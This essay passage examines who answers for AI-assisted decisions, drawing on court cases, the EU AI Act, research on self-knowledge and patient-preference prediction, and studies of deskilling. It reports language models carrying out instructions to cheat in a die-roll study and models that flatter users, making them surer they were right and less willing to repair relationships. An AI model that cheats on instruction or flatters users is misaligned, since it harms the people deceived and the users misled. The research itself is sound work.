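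In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. A page the chatbot linked to contradicted this, and Air Canada refused the refund. The airline suggested, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, called this a "remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make its answers accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one page of the site more than another. Air Canada had to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

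The airline could be liable even if nobody there knew about the false answer, because the question was whether it had been careless. The chatbot couldn't vouch for what it told Moffatt, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for it. That kind of responsibility was missing when the council's staff considered taking the adviser's word for a date. A small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, and this case was easy because the airline ran the chatbot on its own site to answer questions about its own fares.

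### Software and the employer's agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through the platform of Workday, an American company whose software screens applicants. Every application was rejected, one at 1.50 in the morning, less than an hour after he sent it. He sued Workday rather than the employers. American discrimination law covers employers and "any agent" of an employer, but Workday replied that it was only a software vendor.

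In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. Judge Rita Lin contrasted Workday's software with a spreadsheet. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth and discards everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker isn't the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in choosing whom to hire. Mobley alleged that Workday's software did take part, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. Judge Lin thought it made no difference whether software or a person reading CVs did this.

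She also described a gap in liability that would arise if a vendor secretly designed a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges and employers used it without knowing. Workday's lawyer accepted that the employers could be liable for intentional discrimination only if they knew. Unless the vendor counts as an agent, it seems nobody would be liable. This differs from Matthias's gap because the vendor is guilty, but the law doesn't cover it. Courts can close such a gap by reading a statute broadly, but that wouldn't help in Sparrow's case, where there is no culprit.

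The claims that Judge Lin allowed to proceed don't require guilt either. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination because Mobley hadn't alleged facts showing that Workday meant to discriminate. She kept the disparate impact claim, which concerns practices that disadvantage a protected group, whatever anyone intended. Legislators can drop part of the knowledge condition in this way when they care more about compensation and prevention than about blame.

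A legal agent is someone who acts on another's behalf and under their control, by mutual agreement, as an estate agent does. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, uses this old definition to defend Judge Lin's reasoning. A sheepdog may be a minimal agent in the philosophical sense, but it can't be a legal agent. A company can be one, whether or not philosophers are right that companies have beliefs and goals. So the alleged agent in the case is Workday, the company, not its software. Chang blurs this by concluding that "the algorithm was always the agent", although the essay's argument is about vendors.

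The law also requires less for control than Matthias does. Chang argues that employers control Workday's software even though they can't inspect its decision rules, because they can switch features off, override results or end the contract, and a right to control counts even if nobody uses it. This would not satisfy Matthias, since an employer who never uses the right doesn't know what the software is doing.

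For Chang, whether a company is an employer's agent depends on who holds the power to decide. A company that publishes a model's weights is not an agent, because no employer has given it a task. Software that only recommends is harder to classify. Chang would count the vendor as an agent if recruiters almost never override the recommendation, which is close to the CJEU's test for credit scores. California adopted a similar definition of "agent" in its employment rules of October 2025. Chang treats the agreement between the judge, the California regulators and Mobley's lawyers as independent support for the theory. However, the regulators finished their text after the ruling, and the lawyers' current complaint came later still, so both may have followed the ruling.

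In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, Rehak (2025) objects that calling AI systems agents diverts attention from the companies and authorities that build, buy and use them. The clerk's excuse that "the system decided to book" is an example. But in Mobley's case the word "agent" brings a company within reach of the law, because it applies to the company and not to its product.

No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated; the 2024 ruling only assumed that Mobley's allegations were true. In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed applicants over forty to join the age claim. In July 2026 she refused Workday permission for an early appeal, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). More than 15,000 people had joined by 10 November 2026, when Workday asked her to break up the group and refuse a wider class action, according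 to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of these people. It also says that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court could assess agency only job by job. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

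If Workday is right about the recruiters, the case may depend on thousands of small facts about how closely each one followed the software. The recruiters' own recollections would be weak evidence, and records of how often they advanced candidates the software had ranked low would be better.

### The EU's human oversight duty

The EU's AI Act tries to secure human control before anything goes wrong. Article 14 requires makers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

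These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for many systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, delayed them when it came into force on 27 July, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates: 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have to meet EU safety rules. Until then, applicants and borrowers in the EU have to rely on older law, including Article 22.

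Like meaningful human control, the oversight duty requires people who understand the system and can change what it does. Its effectiveness will depend on their working conditions. An overseer with 200 applications to check in a morning has the authority to overrule the software but no time to find a reason to. If the software then proves to have discriminated, her signature will be on every rejection, and she will have become the crumple zone that Elish describes. The Act partly guards against this by also placing duties on makers and employers. But an overseer who knows about automation bias may still fail to resist it, and a law can't easily require her to disagree when she should.

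### Whether people cheat more through machines

People may also use a machine to deliberately do something they would rather not answer for. Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues tested this in 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, reported in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). In the main task, participants saw the result of a die roll and earned more money the higher the number they reported. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine do it.

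The researchers varied how participants instructed the machine. Some wrote explicit rules, such as what to report after rolling a three. Others chose a set of past reports, honest or dishonest, for the machine to learn from. A third group set a dial between maximum accuracy and maximum profit. About 95 per cent of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about 75 per cent when they wrote rules, about half when they chose the training data, and 12 to 16 per cent when they set the dial. The pattern was similar whether participants had to use the machine or could choose whether to use it.

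The dial produced the most cheating, although it gave people all the control they needed over the result. They knew roughly what would happen but never had to tell a lie or write one down. The machine left their knowledge and control intact but made both easier to ignore. The figures are a poor guide to how many people would cheat at work, because the sums were small and the profit setting may have looked like an invitation from the researchers to cheat.

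In further studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a language model or another person. They did not consistently ask the machine for more cheating than they asked of people, which suggests that the vagueness of the dial mattered more than delegating to a machine. When the instructions called for full cheating, the models complied roughly 60 to 95 per cent of the time, while human agents did so roughly 25 to 40 per cent of the time, even though they stood to gain by it. Explicitly forbidding the models to cheat at this particular task reduced their compliance more than general appeals to honesty did, but usually didn't eliminate it. The studies tested models from 2023 and 2024, and later ones may refuse more often.

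A human assistant who refuses to lie protects the victim and makes the person who gave the order think about it. An obedient machine removes that check, which is a reason to blame the person giving instructions more rather than less, since nobody else could object. The knowledge condition should also account for deliberate ignorance. A manager who turns a dial to "profit" and avoids asking how the profit arises doesn't know the details, but she has arranged not to know them, rather like Aristotle's drunk.

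The clerk's instruction to get the mural ready for the meeting was more like a dial than a set of rules. If she was vague because she suspected that the system would book the screen and wanted it to, she is to blame for the lost deposit. If this never occurred to her, she owes the council an account of what she asked for and why she didn't check. Whoever let the system make payments without approval has more to explain, because that decision created the risk and a spending limit would have removed it. The city bears the loss either way, unless the supplier had promised that the system would never pay for anything without asking.

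## AI and how people understand themselves

To explain the booking to the council, the clerk has to know what she intended. She may no longer be sure whether she left the instruction vague because she was in a hurry or because she half hoped the system would go ahead. Software could search years of her emails and infer how she usually behaves when a decision is awkward, but it isn't clear how far that inference could replace her own explanation.

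Her difficulty concerns how one person understands herself. AI may also change what a society believes human beings are. The two kinds of understanding can differ in accuracy, since someone with a mistaken theory of human nature may still understand herself very well.

### Predicting a choice and making it

People can learn about themselves the same way they learn about others. A woman who has given up on four diets can predict that she will give up on the fifth. But people answer many questions about themselves without examining themselves. *Precis of Authority and Estrangement* (Moran, 2004) distinguishes a theoretical stance towards oneself from a deliberative one. In the theoretical stance, a person discovers something that is already the case, such as what she was about to do before the phone rang. In the deliberative stance, she answers a question such as "What am I going to do now?"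 by deciding what to do.

Beliefs work in a similar way. If a resident asks a councillor whether she believes the mural's hedge dates from after 1950, the councillor normally thinks about the hedge, not herself. Moran calls this transparency. It explains how she can answer without studying her own behaviour, and why others usually accept her answer, since she is making up her mind and is responsible for the result.

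Moran (2007), in *Replies to Critics*, adds the example of someone who wonders whether to tell a friend what a reader said about the friend's manuscript, and concludes that on balance she doesn't want to. She needs no further step to turn this conclusion into her desire. By contrast, a smoker who can't rely on her decision to quit may need outside aids, and she has to watch herself to see whether they work, much as she would watch somebody else.

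Suppose the councillor hasn't decided how to vote, and a model trained on her past votes and speeches gives a probability of 0.9 that she will vote for the screen. The forecast may be very reliable, but it gives her no reason to prefer the screen, because it isn't about the farm workers, the painter or the wall. If she always voted as the model predicted, its predictions would all come true, even if they were random.

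Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, gives a more extreme example. Neuroscientists put a chip in a volunteer's brain and tell her that they will make her go for a walk at lunchtime. She believes them, so she predicts that she will walk. But to walk intentionally, she still has to decide to, and predicting a decision isn't the same as making it.

Hieronymi dislikes talk of separate stances because it suggests that people must ignore predictions about themselves while deciding. She prefers to distinguish two questions, whether I will do something and whether to do it, which call for different reasons. A prediction can still help answer the second. A witness may agree to testify partly because she predicts that she will not lose her nerve. Predictions of weakness are harder to use well. In a case Hieronymi takes from the philosopher Stephen White, Pierre expects to betray a friend's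 secret eventually, so he tells it now to impress people. In another version, he tells it now because he would otherwise let it slip later, when it would do much more damage. Only the first Pierre uses his weakness as an excuse to get something he would otherwise have to give up. Someone whose app correctly predicts a lapse from her diet could likewise respond by keeping pizza out of the house or by deciding that she might as well order one.

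Since at least 2014, journalists have written that Google or Facebook knows people better than they know themselves. *Better than they know themselves* (2025), which collects such claims, accepts that algorithms can outdo people's self-knowledge in some respects. But it argues that failing to know oneself fully is part of being a person, so anything that bypassed this failure wouldn't really know the person. This argument is unconvincing because a friend who notices a man's jealousy before he does can know about both the jealousy and his failure to notice it. A better answer, based on Moran's distinction, is that people would still have to make their own decisions even if the predictions about them were perfect.

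### Predicting what a patient would want

A forecast is more useful when the person can no longer decide. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman who is in a persistent vegetative state six months after her heart stopped. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want doctors to keep feeding her artificially. In such cases doctors often ask relatives to choose as the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgement. Relatives find this distressing and often guess wrong. A 2006 review by Shalowitz and colleagues put their accuracy at 68 per cent.

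Earlier researchers had proposed predicting a patient's wishes from surveys of people of similar age, gender and background. Critics objected that this ignored the patient's own reasons. Earp and colleagues therefore proposed the P4, a language model further trained on the patient's emails, posts, medical records and perhaps questionnaires. It would predict which treatment she would want, how she would want others to decide for her, and how certain she would be.

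Nobody had built a personalised patient preference predictor when the idea was proposed. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers have since made a similar prototype, with an accuracy of up to 70.6 per cent. Relatives predict patients' preferences about as accurately, although the tests differed. The paper also cites a study in which models used long interviews with 1,052 people to predict their answers to a survey. The models matched people's answers about 85 per cent as often as the people matched their own answers when they repeated the survey two weeks later. If people gave the same answer 80 per cent of the time, for example, the models would have predicted 68 per cent of their answers correctly (0.85 × 0.80).

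Even a perfect P4 would only predict what the patient would have decided, which *Paediatric Preference Prediction* calls the counterfactual question. The patient would still not have made the decision. The claim that others should act on the prediction is a separate, ethical one. In *It is not about autonomy*, Annoni (2024) argues that giving a patient the "right" treatment isn't the same as respecting her autonomy. He thinks such tools could instead be justified by honouring her identity or easing the burden on her relatives. Earp and colleagues suggest asking people in advance whether they want a P4 and which data it may use. This is a good answer for patients who agreed, because they made a decision themselves, but it doesn't help with patients who were never asked.

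Other critics say a machine can't appreciate the patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that relatives may not appreciate them either. A relative may just remember what the patient said she wanted, and acting on that would not usually be thought disrespectful. But this relative is reporting the patient's own decision, whereas a P4 may be predicting a decision she never made.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, turns a similar point into a dilemma. If the patient's writings express her wishes, her family would do better to read them, along with the dates and context that training strips out. If they don't, the model fills the gap with patterns from its general training text, so it guesses from other people's preferences but writes in the patient's style, which could easily mislead her family. Marchegiani proposes a search tool that finds the patient's own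 statements for and against a treatment and leaves relatives and doctors to weigh them.

The P4 might combine scattered evidence better than an exhausted family could, though nobody has shown this. A patient may never have mentioned feeding tubes in an email, for example, but may have made hundreds of remarks about pain, religion and independence that point the same way. Earp and colleagues' own example of a useful output cites an email in which a man wrote that he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate. Marchegiani's search tool could find that email too.

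Earp and colleagues also agree with a critic, Schwan, that a P4 should aim to identify the treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, even if she would have chosen differently. For instance, if she refused injections only because needles terrified her, doctors shouldn't withhold drugs now. This seems humane, but somebody has to determine which of her fears and wishes express her values, and she can no longer deliberate and settle that herself.

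### Descriptions that change people

A prediction treats character as something that already exists and only has to be found. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor thinks this is only partly true. In *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* he calls the human being a "self-interpreting animal", and argues that people's interpretations of their experience help to make it what it is. Suppose a man thinks that his sister's success irritates him because she boasts, and then admits to himself that he is envious. The admission may change the feeling as well as his name for it, since he may become ashamed or begin to see her differently.

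A man who resents his sister can be wrong about what he feels, since calling envy "irritation" doesn't get rid of it. Moran argues that describing a feeling in a new way can change it, and that discovering the feeling can't by itself explain the change. The man also has to consider whether his sister has done anything to deserve his resentment. If a chatbot tells him that he is envious and he only takes note of it, his envy may not change much.

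The philosopher Ian Hacking described a related process that affects whole groups, which he called the looping effect. In *Kinds of People*, Hacking (2007) discusses how classifications affect the people classified, and how those effects then change the classifications. *Making up people*, published in the London Review of Books, describes people as "moving targets" because studying them changes them. One of his main examples is multiple personality. When the diagnosis became popular in the United States in the 1970s, patients typically had two or three personalities. Within about a decade the average was 17, and psychiatrists had come to expect such numbers.

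According to Epoché Magazine (2018), Hacking thought that looping occurs only if people know about a classification and identify with it. Users never see most of the profiles that companies compile about them, so these profiles can't cause looping in his sense, though they can still change people's lives, as credit scores do. *Social Media Profiling Continues to Partake in the Development* identifies a trade-off in letting users see and correct their profiles. Users gain some control, but they may also adopt the machine's interpretation of them. A teenager who finds that an app has labelled her "anxious" might delete the label, or she might start noticing every nervous moment and watch more videos about anxiety, until the label fits her better.

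Rees, a philosopher who runs an AI studio and is a visiting fellow at Google, is much more hopeful in *Why AI Is A Philosophical Rupture*. He imagines a private system on a person's own devices that has access to all her messages, documents and photographs. It could show her patterns in her thinking and behaviour, and discuss with her whether they hold her back. He compares this to Greek and Roman philosophers' exercises in self-examination. He insists that she would still have to find her way by her own thinking, which is close to Moran's view. If a councillor learned from such a system that she nearly always sides with whoever spoke last, she would have a good reason to wait an hour before voting on the mural, but she still wouldn't know how to vote.

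A conversation differs from a profile because the user helps to produce the description. Someone who tells an adviser about a quarrel with a friend may get back the word "betrayal", and she may take that word for granted in her next message. The adviser's next answer then builds on hers, so the looping can take minutes instead of years. But the adviser could also ask whether the friend had promised anything. She would then have to think about what the friend did, and might conclude that she has less to be angry about.

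### Making a story of one's actions

Coeckelbergh (2021) argues in *Narrative responsibility and artificial intelligence* that people have a responsibility to make sense of what they do and what happens to them, usually by telling a story about it. He means a task that people can't escape, not a moral duty that others could blame them for neglecting. After an air crash, investigators can find the causes and courts can assign blame, but the bereaved still have to make sense of their loss.

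Coeckelbergh thinks AI already helps people tell the stories of their lives, as a "co-narrator". A health app that sets times for running and eating shapes the story of its user's day, and perhaps her idea of what kind of person she is. But he says people must take the lead, because machines have no consciousness or experience. Otherwise people may end up living in a story that a company wrote for its own purposes.

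His conclusion seems right, but consciousness is probably not the main reason for it. The clerk's sister is conscious and knows her well, but she can't make sense of the booking for the clerk either. Part of making sense of it is deciding what to think of it, whether to regret it and what to do differently, and only the clerk can decide those things.

The emphasis on stories is also open to question. Galen Strawson argued in *Against Narrativity* (2004) that many people don't experience their lives as stories and live no worse for it. Stories can also make a decision seem more considered than it was. If the clerk made the booking in a hurry, without thinking about it, and asks the adviser to help her explain it, the adviser may write that she weighed the shortage of good contractors against the risk to the deposit. That explanation sounds better, and after a few drafts she may remember the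 decision that way, much as analysts in the coin-flip trial gave the agent's arguments as their own reasons.

People use AI to interpret their lives, but this is a small part of their use. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, classified 1.9 per cent of messages as about relationships and personal reflection. Users were sending about 18 billion messages a week, so this comes to more than 300 million each week.

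In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more. So people can't easily tell from how helpful a conversation feels whether it has helped them understand what they did. The experiment compared the two kinds of model with each other, so it doesn't show that a chatbot is worse than a loyal friend, who may also take one's side.

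Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a language model to search about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in 1,000 conversations were severe cases, but these were more common when people discussed relationships and lifestyle. Some users apparently sent personal messages exactly as the model had written them. Users also tended to rate the riskier conversations higher. These findings suggest only a potential for harm, because transcripts rarely show what users went on to believe.

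There is also evidence of benefit. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) gave adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders four weeks with a therapy chatbot that their team had built. The participants' symptoms improved more than those of people on a waiting list. The trial measured how people felt, not how accurately they understood themselves. Both probably improve when a depressed man stops believing that he ruins everything, but a man who learns to blame his wife for everything may feel better without understanding himself any better.

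### Rees on humans and machines

Rees also thinks that AI is undermining a picture of human beings that has lasted for almost 400 years. His argument is roughly this:

1. Since the 1630s, people have drawn a sharp line between humans, who have intelligence and an inner life, and machines, which have neither.
2. Modern ideas of agency, creativity, language, freedom and much else rest on this line, because thinkers used them to say what lifts humans above mere mechanism.
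3. AI systems based on deep learning aren't alive, but they learn, use language and handle situations that their makers never foresaw.
4. So the line no longer holds, and people have to rethink the ideas that rest on it.

René Descartes wrote in the *Discourse on the Method* (1637) that a machine might utter words but could never arrange them to answer whatever people said to it, as even the dullest human being can. Language models now routinely do this, so anyone who relied on Descartes' test to tell humans from machines needs another one.

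But many of the ideas on Rees's list are much older than the 1630s. Aristotle explained deliberation and voluntary action partly by comparing adults with children and other animals. Not everyone in the modern period accepted the line between humans and machines, either. Hobbes called reason "reckoning", and the French doctor Julien Offray de La Mettrie published *Man a Machine* in 1747. An idea can also remain useful after the contrast that made it popular has gone. For example, people will still need to know whether a promise was free or forced, whatever machines can do.

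Rees says AI has shown that something can have agency without life or an inner self. This is true of minimal agency, but it doesn't follow that a machine can answer for what it has done. His claim therefore challenges the view that only living things can pursue goals, but gives much less reason to doubt that people owe one another explanations.

Rees also compares AI with writing. He cites the classicist Bruno Snell, who argued that Homer had no general word for the mind and that the Greeks developed the idea of an inner life only later. Rees thinks that writing made this change possible and that AI could bring about another as great. In *Shame and Necessity* (1993), the philosopher Bernard Williams objected to Snell's argument, saying that Homer's characters plainly deliberate, decide and regret, whatever words they have for it. If Williams is right, people could give up much of their modern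 vocabulary for the mind and still understand their own choices in much the same way.

### Vallor's mirror

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, fears that AI will keep people repeating old thoughts, whereas Rees hopes it will let them think thoughts nobody has had before. In *The AI Mirror* (2024), she compares AI systems trained on human data to mirrors. On her view, a model that writes like a person is no more a second mind than the face in a mirror is a second face. The model reflects what people have already said and done, magnifying some groups and prejudices while leaving others out.

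Vallor warns that people will take this image as a guide to what they are and what they should do next. She draws on the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who thought that humans have no fixed nature and must keep making themselves. New problems may require kinds of courage or cooperation that are rare in the record, and a machine that extends old patterns can't choose them for people.

This resembles Moran's point about forecasts, applied to a whole society. If the adviser recommends a screen because other councils have chosen screens, the council learns about those councils' choices. The training data of a model trained on news up to the end of 2021 would have included Santa Monica's vote for a screen, but not its reversal two months later.

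One objection to Vallor's comparison of AI to a mirror is that AI systems don't only reflect what people have done. Some Go programs improved by playing against themselves instead of copying human games. Vallor could reply that people had already decided what counts as winning at Go, and that finding a new way to reach a goal is different from finding a new goal. This is a fair reply, but it means that the mirror comparison describes a model's values better than its methods.

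People have always used the past as a guide, through legal precedents, novels and advice from grandparents. A councillor who reads about other cities' murals can still choose differently. The risk that the past will constrain her choice is greater with a language model, because it turns past decisions and opinions into a direct answer to her question, usually without showing whose views it has drawn on. She could reduce the risk by asking for the cases themselves, including any in which a council later regretted its decision.

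The comparison also understates the effect of the further training developers give a model, partly on which answers people prefer. The models that Cheng and colleagues tested took the user's side more often than other people did, so they weren't simply reflecting how people usually respond to one another. Users' preference for flattery probably explains some of this, but the companies chose to train on that preference and could choose differently.

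## Keeping and developing human judgement

Suppose developers stopped training on users' taste for flattery and built an adviser that was nearly always right. Thomas Smith, a law professor at the University of San Diego, thinks such an adviser would bring a problem of its own. His essay *The Death of Judgment?*, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026), leaves aside machines that make mistakes and considers one whose advice is reliably better than an official's own. His argument runs roughly as follows:

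1. If the adviser is reliably better than the official, it is often rational for her to defer to it.
2. Institutions may demand reasons only from people who depart from a recommendation, which makes deferring the easier course as well.
3. People keep the ability to judge by using it, and she uses it less and less.
4. So a career of sound decisions may leave her unable to judge well without the adviser.
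5. Meaningful human control depends on people who still can.

In *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), Kant blamed people's "immaturity" on a lack of courage to think for themselves. He mocked the comfort of letting a book think for you and a doctor choose your diet. Smith replies that his official was not cowardly, since each of her decisions was sound. Telling her to be braver therefore won't help, and he concludes that preserving judgement is a problem of institutional design.

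Deferring to an AI adviser once weakens a professional's skill very little, much as missing one piano practice does, while the person whose case she is deciding needs the right answer today. The gradual loss of skill therefore doesn't make her individual decisions to defer unsound. She can properly weigh that loss only when she chooses a general policy. Suppose the adviser is right in 90 cases out of 100 and she is right in 70. If she decides ten of every 100 cases alone to stay in practice, she will make about two extra mistakes, and other people will suffer from them.

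### Whose interest it is that a person decides

Smith gives two reasons for preserving human judgement. The first is that when people decide their own affairs, taking part has a value they can weigh for themselves. A man who enjoys planning his garden can ignore a chatbot's better plan, while someone who finds planning tedious can accept it. The second is that when an official decides for others, the people affected have a claim to a decision by an office that can answer for it. Legal Theory Blog quotes Smith as saying that this claim "belongs to the litigant, not the judge," so a judge can't give up judging because she is tired of it or insist on it because she enjoys it.

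Smith reconciles accuracy with judicial independence by allowing a judge to use a machine's analysis but requiring her to "adopt" it, "not merely sign it". On a natural reading, adopting the analysis means following its reasons, finding them good and being able to defend them to the losing side, rather than accepting it because the machine produced it. The litigant then gets the better analysis and a person who answers for it.

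Even the judge can find it hard to tell whether she has really adopted an analysis. Many analysts in the coin-flip trial regarded a recommendation as their own even though coin flips had largely determined it. A stricter test would be to ask the judge to make the best case for the opposite ruling and say what would have changed her mind.

If the claim belongs to the litigant, perhaps he can give it up. If his case is strong, he might prefer the more accurate machine. But his opponent may not agree, and the public may have an interest. A discussion of the project *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* on the legal review site Jotwell argues that in a democracy, anyone who dispenses justice should be subject to the laws they apply. A machine can't stand trial for theft, so on this view it shouldn't convict anyone of theft, whatever the defendant would prefer. This argument opposes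 using machines as judges but doesn't rule them out as advisers.

### Skills that people can give up

People have given up skills before without much harm. Few adults can still do long division quickly, and calculators do it better. Aimee Ellington pooled 54 studies in 2003 and found that using calculators did not hinder how pupils developed mathematical skills. Losing other skills is more of a problem. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher, of accountants who had relied on automated software for more than a decade. When they lost the software, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

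Arithmetic was a good skill to hand over to calculators because the answer doesn't depend on whose calculator it is or how the user phrases the sum. Most wrong answers come from typing mistakes, and a shopper who expects about £40 will notice a total of £400. She no longer does the calculation herself, but she can still estimate, which is the skill she needs to check the calculator.

The council's staff can divide their work in a similar way. Nobody at city hall needs to analyse pigment, and the adviser can search old minutes faster than the clerk. But people still need certain abilities, mostly for framing and weighing. Someone has to know what question the council is deciding, or nobody will notice when the adviser answers a different one. Someone also has to notice if a report leaves out the descendants' letters, recognise when a case is unlike those on which the aid did well, and decide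 how much a date should count against an insult.

But people often acquire these abilities by doing the work they would like to hand over. A clerk who has read hundreds of letters from residents knows what a report on them should contain. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation leaves operators to handle unusual events, which takes more skill than routine operation, but it also removes the routine work that kept them skilled.

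A study of airline pilots suggests that automation may weaken their thinking more than their manual flying. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Pilots need these abilities to notice when the automation has gone wrong.

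### Doctors who find fewer growths without AI

The best-known evidence that AI erodes an existing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 of these examinations. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. When working without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous growth, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before the software was introduced and 22.4 per cent of 648 in the three months after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to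 10.5).

The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so the two groups may have differed. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. The researchers adjusted for age, sex and other factors, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some bias probably remains. She also points out that the study has no figures for how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which strongly affects what they find.

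A larger Norwegian study found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before the period and 27.2 per cent after it. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9 per cent before, 39.5 per cent during and 36.3 per cent after. After adjustment, neither group's change from before to after was statistically significant, though a modest loss or gain remains possible.

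The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish loss may be temporary. If so, the loss is more a lapse of attention than a lost skill, because doctors who expect AI to draw a box around a growth may search less carefully. That would still matter to patients examined on a day without AI.

Both studies measured whether doctors saw something that was there, not how well they made decisions such as how to treat a frail patient for whom removing a growth is risky. Detection is part of judgement, because doctors can't consider what they have missed, but a doctor's detection rate could fall while the rest of her judgement stayed the same.

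### Learning with an assistant that gives answers

People who use AI while learning a skill may fail to acquire it. Anthropic ran a randomised trial with 52 mostly junior software engineers, who had to write two features using a Python library they didn't know. Half had an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request. The AI group finished the features only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. Minutes later, everyone took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 per cent and the other group 67 per cent.

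The largest gap was on debugging, which means finding what is wrong with code and why. Debugging is the skill in the quiz closest to what a supervisor of AI has to do. Engineers without AI had run into more errors and had to resolve them, which may have taught them how. But a quiz taken minutes after the task mainly tests comprehension and recall, and nobody checked whether the difference lasted. The quiz also didn't test whether the engineers could decide which features were worth building.

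Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Twelve engineers who relied on it to write or fix their code averaged under 40 per cent, while another 12 who also asked it for explanations, or asked only about concepts, averaged 65 per cent or more. The engineers chose their own approaches, so the second group may have scored higher because they were keener to learn.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar pattern in experiments with 1,222 people. In the second experiment, participants worked through fraction problems, some of them with an AI assistant that the researchers then removed without warning. On the last three problems, people who had started with the assistant solved 71 per cent and the others solved 77 per cent. Those who said they had mostly asked the assistant for answers solved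 65 per cent, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent. The people who had asked for answers also skipped 13 per cent of these problems, compared with 7 per cent in the group without AI.

Giving up early is more relevant to judgement than getting a fraction wrong, because good deliberation often requires people to keep going when they can't yet see an answer. But the participants faced no penalty for skipping and had just lost a helpful tool, so after a session of about 15 minutes, some may have been annoyed rather than less able to persist. The result is a reason to study people over months, but it doesn't show how months of use would affect them.

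*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that the large datasets on AI use contain millions of observations but no measure of what anyone learned. Learning can't be reliably inferred from the work people submit, because a programmer who understands her code and one who doesn't may submit the same work.

### Tutors that hold back the answer

Some AI tutors have improved learning, and their designers usually tried to make students do the thinking. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, reports that Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested two designs on nearly 1,000 secondary-school pupils. With an open chatbot, pupils' practice scores rose 48 per cent, but they did 17 per cent worse than other pupils in a later exam without AI. With a tutor designed to make pupils work on the problem, practice scores rose 127 per cent and exam results were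 no worse.

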